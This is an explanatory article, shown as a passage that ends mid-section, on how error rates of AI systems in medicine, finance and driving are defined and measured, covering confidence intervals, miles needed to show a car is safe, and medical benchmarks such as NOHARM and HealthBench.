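# Measuring the error rates of AI systems in healthcare, finance and driving

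## What counts as an error in medicine, finance and driving

An error rate is the number of errors a system makes divided by the number of chances it had to make one. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and their regulators use these rates to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is good enough to rely on. In medicine, some AI programs look for tumors on scans, while large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, answer questions and write documents. Banks and other lenders use models to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments and forecast trading losses. The robotaxi company Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

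Published error rates from the three sectors rarely measure the same thing, even when the figures look alike. A 2% error rate could mean that a scan-reading program missed one cancer in fifty, which is a serious failing. It could also mean that one approved loan in fifty went unpaid, which might be a good result for the lender.

### The parts of an error rate

Reading an error rate takes five pieces of information:

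- The event that counts as an error. For a car, this might be any crash at all, or only a crash that injures someone.
- The reference standard, meaning whatever decides that an output was wrong. For an exam question, it is the answer key.
- The exposure, meaning how many cases, decisions or miles the system handled. Ten crashes in 1 million miles and ten crashes in 100 million miles are the same count and very different rates.
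- The severity weight, meaning how heavily a bad error counts against a slight one. A reviewer of medical notes might decide that one missing allergy matters as much as twenty misspelled names.
- The baseline, meaning the figure on the other side of the comparison. For a driverless car, it is often the crash rate of human drivers in the same city.

Patient-safety researchers had trouble comparing error rates long before they had AI to measure. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a 44-item checklist for reporting such studies, because different methods kept producing rates that readers could not compare. Studies also differ in how they measure exposure. One study quoted in the paper counts harmful events per 1,000 days that patients spent in the hospital, while another counts harms per 100 admissions. Forty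 harms per 100 admissions equals 80 per 1,000 patient days if the average stay is five days, but 40 if it is ten.

The table below shows how each sector usually defines the parts. Severity has no column because most of these counts either ignore it or include only serious cases.

| Sector and task | What counts as an error | Who or what decides | Exposure | Usual baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: diagnosis | A missed disease or a false alarm | Further tests and later diagnoses | Patients | Doctors working without AI |
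| Medicine: advice | A harmful suggestion, or silence about a needed step | A panel of physicians | Cases | Physicians, or doing nothing |
| Medicine: notes | A false, invented or missing statement | A reviewer with the recording or transcript | Notes | Notes that doctors write, or rival products |
| Finance: questions | A wrong answer | An answer key or an expert | Questions | Other models, or human analysts |
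| Finance: lending | A loan that defaults, or refusal of a good applicant | The repayment record, which exists only for approved loans | Loans or applications | The previous scoring method, or the predicted default rate |
| Finance: fraud | A false alert or a missed fraud | An investigator or the customer | Payments or alerts | The previous system |
| Finance: trading risk | A loss larger than the forecast | The day's results | Trading days | The number of such days the forecast implies |
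| Driving: crashes | A crash of a given severity | A police or company report | Miles | Human drivers in the same area |
| Driving: takeovers | A human driver taking control | The test driver | Test miles | No accepted one |
| Driving: violations | A traffic offense | A police officer | Miles, where known | The traffic law |

### Medical advice and medical notes

*To Err Is Human*, a well-known American report on patient safety, gave medicine definitions that *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* repeats. An error is a failure to carry out a plan as intended or the use of a wrong plan. It can be an error of commission (doing the wrong thing) or of omission (not doing the right thing). An adverse event is an injury that results from medical care, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Many errors injure nobody, so the rate of errors can be much higher than the rate of harm.

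Tests of AI medical advice usually count errors that could harm someone, since no patient acts on the answers. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, built such a test from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. For each of 100 cases, they listed many actions a doctor might take. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then scored every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's scores. Good advice should include actions scored 7 or higher, so leaving one out is an error of omission. It should avoid actions scored 3 or lower, so recommending one is an error of commission. Actions scored 4 to 6 are not graded for harm.

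In a simplified example, a patient has an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. Failing to mention a urine test or a standard antibiotic is an error of omission, while recommending opioids for the pain or a visit to the emergency room is an error of commission.

Severity depends on how far the score is from the middle of the scale: 1 and 9 are severe, 2 and 8 moderate, 3 and 7 mild. In the overall score, one severe error counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of AI systems stayed stable when the weights shifted a little. They did not derive them from what happened to patients, so the weights are a sensible way to rank products but weak evidence of how much worse one mistake is than another.

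Two more of their choices affect the error counts in opposite directions. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians graded it so, which lowers the number of severe errors. The LLM that marks the answers often scores an action as missing when the advice implies it without stating it, which raises the number of omissions. Whether an implied step is really an omission depends on the reader, because a specialist would fill the gap without noticing, while a hurried generalist who treats the answer as complete might not.

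Clinical notes raise a similar difficulty. An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. A reviewer can check the draft against the recording, but still has to decide whether a reasonable inference or a trivial gap counts as a fault. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues found that the share of faulty notes in one sample ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the review standard.

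### Missed cases and false alarms

A yes-or-no diagnosis can be wrong in only two ways, by missing a disease that is present or by reporting one that is absent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists read one group's scans with AI support and the other group's by standard double reading without AI.

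The table below scales the AI-supported group to 100,000 women. Its counts are reconstructed from three rounded figures. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers. HealthDay's summary of the trial, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings, and a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

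| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 640 found | 1,488 false alarms |
| No alarm | 155 missed | 97,717 correctly cleared |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases a system catches, here 640 of 795, or 80.5%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly does not flag, here 97,717 of 99,205, or 98.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 640 of 2,128, or about 30%. Standard double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% and the same specificity. The "missed" box may overstate errors, because a cancer that appears between screenings may have been invisible or absent on the day of the scan.

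This table gives several valid error rates. Screening missed 19.5% of cancers. It raised a false alarm for 1.5% of women without cancer, but about 70% of its alarms were false. It misjudged 1.6% of all women screened.

The overall error rate of 1.6% is the least useful figure. A rule that cleared every woman without looking at a scan would misjudge only the 795 women with cancer, or 0.8%. That is half the screening program's error rate, but the rule would find no cancers. Weighting errors by severity corrects for this. Screening does better than clearing everyone only if a missed cancer counts as more than about 2.3 false alarms, and hardly anyone would weight it lower than that.

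### Finance

Fraud detection has the same two-by-two structure, but its target is rarer. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that a filter has the same sensitivity and specificity as the mammography program. Out of 100,000 payments, it would catch about 80 of the 100 frauds and block about 1,500 legitimate payments. The bank could accurately report an error rate of about 1.5% across all payments, while the staff who investigate alerts would find that about 95% of them are false.

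Questions to an LLM, such as what a company's debt was last year, look simpler to grade because many of the answers can be checked against a key. Financial advice has no answer key, so an expert has to judge it, much like medical advice.

Errors in lending are harder to measure because a lender learns whether approved borrowers repay, but seldom learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its repayment records therefore don't show when it has refused a good customer. A lender can cut its default rate by refusing more people. This lowers the error it measures, but increases the number of good customers it wrongly refuses, which it doesn't measure.

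It makes sense to judge a lending model by whether defaults exceed its forecast over many loans, because a single default doesn't always mean the model made a mistake. If a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 3% chance of default and three of them default, the forecast was right, although three loans failed.

Bank supervisors count how often a bank's trading losses exceed its forecasts. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets a bank use its own risk model only if the model keeps passing this test. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, each day the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an "exception." An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions over 250 trading days, since 1% of 250 is 2.5. Supervisors accept up to four without raising the bank's capital requirement. They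 raise it for five to nine, although the Committee concedes that an accurate model can also produce that many. Ten or more almost certainly means that the model is faulty.

The rule covers banks' risk models in general, not AI in particular, but it is a useful contrast with medicine. Zero errors is not the target, because a bank with no exceptions for years may be forecasting losses that are too high. The count also ignores severity, so a loss slightly above the forecast and a loss ten times the forecast are one exception each. If missing data prevent the bank from computing the day's forecast or result, that day also counts as an exception.

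### Driving

Counting a car's errors requires knowing whether the car or the human was driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the human must "constantly supervise" it (SAE Update, 2022). At Level 4, the car drives itself without human supervision under certain conditions, such as within a set part of a city. General Motors' and Ford's hands-free highway systems are Level 2, and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. A Level 2 crash rate therefore reflects failures by either the car or the driver, including drivers trusting the system too much.

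The usual measure of driving error is crashes per mile, but human drivers and companies that run automated cars have to report different kinds of crashes. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes go unreported, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies that run automated cars report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, under a rule called the Standing General Order. Until a change in 2025, that rule covered even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Comparing the two sets of reports directly would make automated cars look far worse than they are.

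The IIHS researchers counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash counted if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Someone had to judge each report, so the reference standard is partly expert opinion, as it is for medical advice.

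Because crashes are rare, regulators have looked for signs of trouble that appear sooner. California has long required companies to report "disengagements," in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or other concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. One reason is that a nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, which makes the same software look worse. The reports also leave out cars in commercial service, which carry most passengers.

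In April 2026 California adopted rules that shift attention to the car's own behavior. Companies must report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles traveled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Counting hard braking requires an exact definition. The DMV's earlier proposal defined it as losing at least 3 meters per second of speed (about 7 miles per hour) while slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Since July 1, 2026, police have also been able to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

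The number of errors attributed to a driving system depends on which events are counted, as a dispute in November 2026 showed. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard." Three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo told Sataua that there were no injuries or collisions. Incidents without a collision don't add to a crash rate. Waymo's statistics and the DMV's warning can therefore both be accurate, because Waymo was counting crashes and the DMV was counting failures to respond to hazards.

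### Four meanings of "elevated"

People who call an AI system's error rate high may be comparing it with the error rate of human professionals, the results of doing nothing, what the system's exam scores would suggest, or the error rates of AI in other sectors. The same system can have a high error rate by one comparison but not by another. Wu and colleagues provide data for three of these comparisons. Across the AI systems they tested, advice carried the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

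That is not clearly high compared with human professionals. The researchers also gave cases to 101 generalist physicians, and many of the AI systems working alone scored better than the physicians, even when the physicians had AI help. Specialists might have done better, but they would have had an advantage because specialists wrote the marking scheme. In driving, the human crash rate includes crashes by drunk and drowsy drivers, so beating it does not prove that a car is safer than a sober, attentive person. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" if they are going to expand.

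Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the medical cases, a higher rate than for any AI system in the test. This baseline makes sense in medicine because an untreated patient may get sicker. It makes much less sense in driving and lending, where a parked car causes few crashes and a lender that refuses everyone has no defaults, even though neither provides the service it is meant to.

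LLMs now score so well on traditional tests of medical knowledge that their scores barely differ, yet some of these models still gave potentially dangerous advice in up to a quarter of cases. This is partly because an exam question typically has one right answer, while a consultation calls for several actions, and one serious omission is enough to make it fail. Exam scores therefore don't show a hospital how safe a system's advice will be.

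The comparison between sectors is the weakest of the four because the rates are measured in different units. Wu and colleagues caution that their figures are not rates of real clinical events, whereas crash rates count crashes that happened. To show that AI errs more in medicine than in driving, researchers would first have to choose a common harm, such as serious injury, and a common measure of exposure, such as hours of use or people served. The choice of exposure measure could easily change which system looks safer.

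## How many cases or miles it takes to establish an error rate

A test can produce an error rate far from the true one by chance. A system that errs in 2% of cases will make no errors in a test of 50 cases about a third of the time. A published error rate should therefore include the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. The errors that matter most in medicine and driving are rare, so the range for them is often wide.

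### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system handles n cases and makes no errors. If its true error rate is p, it gets each case right with probability 1 − p, and it gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to look for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A true rate above 3/n would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

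Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations with no reported blood vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations in the largest series to 12 in 100 in the smallest.

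In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a Google chatbot called AMIE interviewed 100 patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation, ready to stop it if it looked harmful, but none had to be stopped. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, there would have been about 43 stops if patients had used the chatbot before all 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study.

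The 3% limit combines two versions of the system, because the researchers switched to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations. Fifty conversations without a stop support a limit of only about 6% for either version. The limit also doesn't cover patients with mental health complaints or known pregnancies, whom the researchers excluded. It applies to stops, not to every kind of mistake. Supervisors spoke up on three occasions, once to correct AMIE for placing a patient's past surgery in the future. If that counts as an error, the rate is 1 in 100 and the upper limit is nearly 5%.

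### Intervals for cases and for miles

Once a system has made some errors, evaluators can estimate a lower limit for its true error rate as well as an upper one. The range between these limits is a confidence interval. If the test were repeated on many samples, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them would contain the true rate.

Each case either contains an error or doesn't, so researchers use a binomial interval. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed error rate p, where the standard error for n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). AMIE's list of possible diagnoses missed the final diagnosis in 10 of 98 patients, or 10.2%. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4% to 16%.

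Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for language model tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which would include many medical ones. The simple formula fails most obviously on a perfect score, where it gives a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that no uncertainty remains. Other binomial methods, such as the Wilson interval, avoid this problem. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, an independent clinician checked 12 of the AI scribe errors and agreed with all 12, which gives a Wilson interval of 75.8% to 100% for the share of errors that were genuine.

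A car can crash twice in one mile, so miles can't be treated as separate trials. A Poisson interval needs only the number of events and the assumption that they happen independently at a steady rate. For a large count, the interval is roughly the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, so 100 crashes give a range of about 80 to 120. The exact interval is better for small counts. For three crashes, it runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends of the interval by the miles driven gives the range for the crash rate.

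### Miles needed to show that a car is safe

Under the Poisson assumption, the probability of driving a given distance without a death is e^(−rate × miles). Setting this to 0.05 gives

miles = −ln(0.05) / rate

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, using the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is no deadlier than the average human driver. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

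Kalra and Paddock thought this impractical because a fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. That part of their argument is out of date. Waymo reported in June 2026 that its robotaxis drive more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate they would cover the distance in about 16 months.

Showing that a car is somewhat safer than people is much harder. Suppose it causes 20% fewer deaths. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average and the car 2.4, and nobody could tell the two apart from one record. More driving helps, but slowly, because the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the miles while the random variation grows with their square root. The formula Kalra and Paddock use is

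miles = car's rate × (2.487 / (human rate − car's rate))²

The 2.487 is the sum of 1.645, which sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842, which gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (known as the study's power). The formula gives about 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car 99, a gap of 25, or roughly 2.5 times the square root of 99. Driving that far at 4 million miles a week would take more than 50 years. By the same formula, the test would require 215 billion miles for a car that is only 5% safer and roughly 1.1 billion for one that halves the death rate.

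These figures are somewhat low because they treat the death rate from human driving as a known constant. That rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so it could change during the years it takes to test a car.

The same problem arises in medicine. Showing that one system errs in 8% of cases and another in 10% takes about 2,500 cases for each, at the same confidence and power. Medical researchers can reduce this number by giving both systems the same cases, which road testers cannot do because two cars never meet exactly the same traffic. Miller recommends analyzing the difference case by case, because systems tend to err on the same questions. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, this roughly halves the number of cases needed.

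### Counting injuries instead of deaths

More frequent events settle the question sooner. Kalra and Paddock repeated their calculations for injuries and crashes, using the rates that reach official statistics:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
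| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta were enough to establish a reduction in injury crashes, but not in crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The reductions of 86% in injury crashes and 94% in crashes where an airbag went off were statistically significant. Waymo also had no crashes with a serious or fatal injury, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance, so a driver no better than average would have no such crashes 30% of the time.

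One option is to measure a frequent outcome in place of a rare one. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argued for counting crashes rather than deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal. He estimated that 100 cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year. Thomas (2016), in a reply under the same title, added that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

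Both points matter because the argument assumes that the same share of crashes is deadly whoever is driving. For serious injuries, Waymo's figures suggest that the share can change. Its human benchmark has one serious-injury crash for every 18 injury crashes. Its own rates over 271 million miles imply about three serious-injury crashes among roughly 180 injury crashes, or one in 60. Because three is a small count, the Poisson interval is wide, from about one in 20 to one in 300. The human share is also approximate, because Waymo raised the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes but did not adjust the serious-injury figure.

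Injury crashes were down 82% and serious ones 95%, so the more frequent outcome understated the improvement here. In another case, it could just as easily overstate the improvement. A car might be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in city traffic and still misread an unusual scene at freeway speed. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so its results don't cover this risk.

### Cases that are not independent

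These formulas are all valid only if the cases are independent. Notes from the same consultation may share errors, because one mumbled answer about allergies can affect all of them. The scribe audit covered 565 notes from only 142 consultations, so Fox and colleagues calculated their interval with a bootstrap, in which a computer drew whole consultations at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the rate, repeating this process 10,000 times. The share of faulty notes was 31.3%, with an interval of 27.0% to 35.6%. Treating the notes as independent would have given a slightly narrower interval of 27.6% to 35.3%.

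The effect can be much bigger. The 1,100 tasks in the advice test by Wu and colleagues are 100 cases plus ten variants of each, with details changed that shouldn't affect the advice. The researchers measured a similarity of 0.5 to 0.85 between results within a case, where 0 means no more alike than results from different cases and 1 means identical.

A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1) × similarity, where m is the number of versions of each case, here 11. The divisor is between 6 and 9.5, so the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. For an error rate of 10%, the margin is then 4 to 5 percentage points either way, compared with less than 2 if all 1,100 were independent. Wu and colleagues account for the similarity between versions by resampling whole cases. The versions are still useful for testing whether irrelevant details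 change a system's advice, but they can't replace new patients.

Cars that share software raise the same difficulty. The California construction closure produced three events, one for each Waymo car involved, but they probably weren't independent evidence about the software.

### From sentences to notes and from steps to tasks

An error rate also depends on the unit being counted, so a vendor could accurately report a low rate and a critic a high one for the same output. Suppose an AI scribe gets 1% of sentences wrong and the errors are independent. The probability that a 50-sentence note has no errors is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so about 39% of notes contain at least one.

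Real figures have this problem too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences. If errors were independent, 52% of 50-sentence notes would have invented content in at least one sentence, compared with 26% of 20-sentence notes.

The weak assumption is that errors occur independently. If they cluster, fewer notes contain any. For 50-sentence notes in which 1% of all sentences are wrong, the share of notes with an error can range from 1%, if each note is either entirely wrong or entirely right, to 50%, if no note has more than one error.

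Errors in the scribe audit were clustered. The audit found 618 failures, an average of 1.1 per note, but only 31% of notes had any, and one had 18. If the failures had been scattered at random, about 67% of notes would have had at least one. Much of that gap comes from double counting, because several searches could report the same mistake. The audit's lowest estimate is about 265 distinct errors, which would have affected 37% of notes if scattered at random.

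The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. If an agent preparing a loan file has a 1% chance at each of 100 steps of making a mistake that ruins the file, it completes only 37% of files correctly. To complete 90%, it would need to cut the risk to about 0.1% per step.

Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. On that model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger gap, with the 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths.

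Ord has since changed his mind and, as quoted in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), now thinks the risk falls as a task goes on. The paper argues that the data cannot establish this either, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure per step and half carry 0.1%, the average risk at the first step is about 2.6%. By step 100 the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the average risk among those still running is about 0.13%, although no individual task has become safer.

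An agent can also make a mistake and still complete the task. Newer agents in the software study were much better at adapting after an error than older ones, which tended to repeat the failed action. Multiplying per-step success rates would underestimate how often an agent that corrects its own mistakes completes a task. The same calculation would overestimate an agent's success on hard tasks if the per-step rate came from easy ones.

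## Medical test cases graded by doctors

Researchers can compare AI systems directly by giving them all the same written cases, and can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out, with no risk to patients. The error rate depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose and how they mark the answers.

### The NOHARM benchmark

Wu and colleagues drew the cases for NOHARM, their advice test, from 16,399 electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford. They kept the recent ones that had a reply, and three physicians picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. Specialists then reviewed these, and any reviewer could veto a case. The final 100 cases are split evenly among ten specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology.

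The cases are real, but they are not a random sample of what doctors ask. Most describe puzzling but non-urgent problems in outpatients, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or simple office visits. Reviewers also adjusted the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of the cases.

To write the marking scheme, the researchers asked eight LLMs for good and bad recommendations on each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, gave each action three ratings, for a total of 12,747. For 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other. This close agreement partly reflects the habits of academic hospitals, where doctors may order tests that a rural clinic would not.

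The ratings produce two main measures. One is the share of cases in which the advice contains at least one severe error. The other is a score that combines recall (the share of needed actions that the advice included) with precision (the share of its recommendations that were appropriate), both weighted by severity.

As a simplified example, suppose a case needs three actions, and omitting the first would be a severe error (weight 24), the second a moderate error (weight 8) and the third a mild error (weight 1). Advice that omits only the third action has a recall of 32/33, or 97%, while omitting only the first gives 9/33, or 27%. Without weights, recall would be 67% in both cases. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 27%, the score is 42%, while an ordinary average would be 59%.

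### What the AI systems got wrong

The researchers tested 45 LLMs and four clinical AI tools, and based their main results on 20 of the LLMs and all four tools. The clinical tools, which look up medical references before answering, had the lowest error rates. The best system put 2.9% of cases at risk of severe harm and the worst put 24.6% at risk, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test or treatment that the advice never mentioned. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the scores of general LLMs but lowered those of the clinical tools.

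Every system also did worse on the 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed, though scores fell less for the clinical tools than for the general LLMs. A score on the original 100 cases therefore somewhat overstates how well a system would do if another doctor described the same patient differently.

Public test cases can end up in a model's training data, which would make its score meaningless. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues published some cases and kept others private. When they made two models memorize the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed such a gap between public and private scores, which is good evidence that the ranking reflects more than memorized answers.

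### Severe errors and cases with severe errors

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, reported noticeably different numbers from the July 2026 revision:

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in the main results | 31 | 24 |
| Tasks | 100 cases | 100 cases and 1,000 variants |
| Cases with potential for severe harm | 8.7% to 22.2% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Omissions among severe errors | 76.6% | More than 80% |
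| Weights for mild, moderate and severe errors | 1, 5 and 25 | 1, 8 and 24 |
| Overall score | Combines safety, completeness and restraint | Combines weighted precision and recall |
| Physicians for comparison | 10, on 30 of the cases | 101, in a randomized study |

The lowest rate fell by two-thirds, but this doesn't measure progress in AI, because the models, the tasks and the scoring all changed.

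News coverage of the first version often gave the number of severe errors per 100 cases, which differs from the percentage of cases affected because one case can contain several errors. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the top models made "between 12 and 15 severe errors per 100 clinical cases." The best systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a clinical tool called AMBOSS LiSA, made about 12. PPC Land's summary called these errors "cases per 100," although the lowest share of cases affected was 8.7%. The worst systems made about 40 severe errors per 100 cases, but no system made them in more than 22.2% of cases, so the worst averaged nearly two per affected case.

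The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. PPC Land reports 29 severe errors for doing nothing and 40 for the worst systems, but the first version of the paper concluded that doing nothing was more harmful than any of the models. Both can be true if the 29 errors were spread over nearly 29 cases and the 40 were concentrated in about 22.

### How a rubric works

NOHARM's list of actions is a kind of rubric, a checklist that a grader compares with each answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, a widely used test of medical chatbots, gives each item on the checklist between −10 and +10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the most points an answer could earn:

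score = (points for items met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for recommending emergency care, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for plain language, and takes off 8 for suggesting that the patient wait. An answer that recommends emergency care in plain language scores 15/20, or 0.75. If it also suggests waiting first, it scores 7/20, or 0.35. If it instead includes a dangerous dose of a painkiller, it still scores 0.75, because no item mentions painkillers.

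A rubric score is also hard to convert into an error rate. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 72 real patients from a clinic in Brazil, using 1,147 rubric items. An LLM wrote the items after being given the treatment decisions of the patients' own doctors, which the tested systems did not have. The best system, a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594. An answer can lose points for missing something minor, so this score doesn't mean that 41% of the system's advice was wrong. But an oncologist who reviewed its answers found serious faults, including incorrect recommendations and outdated claims.

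### Errors that rubrics miss

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an answer loses points when it contains an error. OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. A second model then added one error to each answer and left the rest alone. Automated checks removed rewrites that changed too much or whose error seemed unlikely to affect care. Clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of these reviews, the reviewer concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

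An LLM grader then scored the original and the altered answer separately with the benchmark's own rubric. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. The researchers added the share of pairs in which the original scored higher to half the share of ties, so perfect grading would give 1 and random grading 0.5. HealthBench had the highest result, 0.599, which is about what it would get if the original won 30% of pairs, tied 60% and lost 10%. HealthBench Professional was close to chance. It has about two rubric items per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench, so the grader has far fewer facts to check.

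Detection depended on the type of error. The original answer won most of its pairs for only three of the 13 types. The table covers six of them:

| Error added to the answer | Example | How well grading caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | Waiting to see whether chest pain passes | Rubrics often had a relevant item |
| Wrong treatment | Surgery for acute diverticulitis | Rubrics often had a relevant item; an added item for this error type caught 62% |
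| Too much urgency | Emergency care for a tension headache | An added item caught 86% |
| Invented evidence | A study that doesn't exist | An added item caught 91%, but often flagged real studies too |
| Wrong dose | 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache | Among the worst detected |
| Wrong threshold | A blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80 | Among the worst detected |

Poor detection of wrong doses is worrying because the clinical reviewers agreed that dose errors could change a patient's care. The problem is also hard to fix with a longer checklist, since nobody can list every wrong dose of every drug an answer might mention. Adding an item for each type of error helped, but the items specified what the grader should look for.

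Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim in an answer against web searches. On 380 pairs that had tied, this method caught about 78% of the added errors, and it was among its most effective on doses. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so some of the flags may have been correct.

Because the experiment used artificial errors, it doesn't show how often real answers contain them, but it does show that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer is free of dangerous mistakes. NOHARM, which was not part of the experiment, lists harmful actions as well as needed ones. But its list is fixed, so it could miss a harmful suggestion that nobody anticipated, while the omission of any needed action on the list can be detected. This may be one reason why omissions make up so much of its total.

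### Omissions when a patient asks

NOHARM's questions come from doctors, while *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) examines what chatbots leave out when a patient asks. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios, most designed so that a cautious answer would leave the patient in danger. Six models answered each scenario ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick. Each answer received separate scores for omission (0 to 4) and commission (0 to 3).

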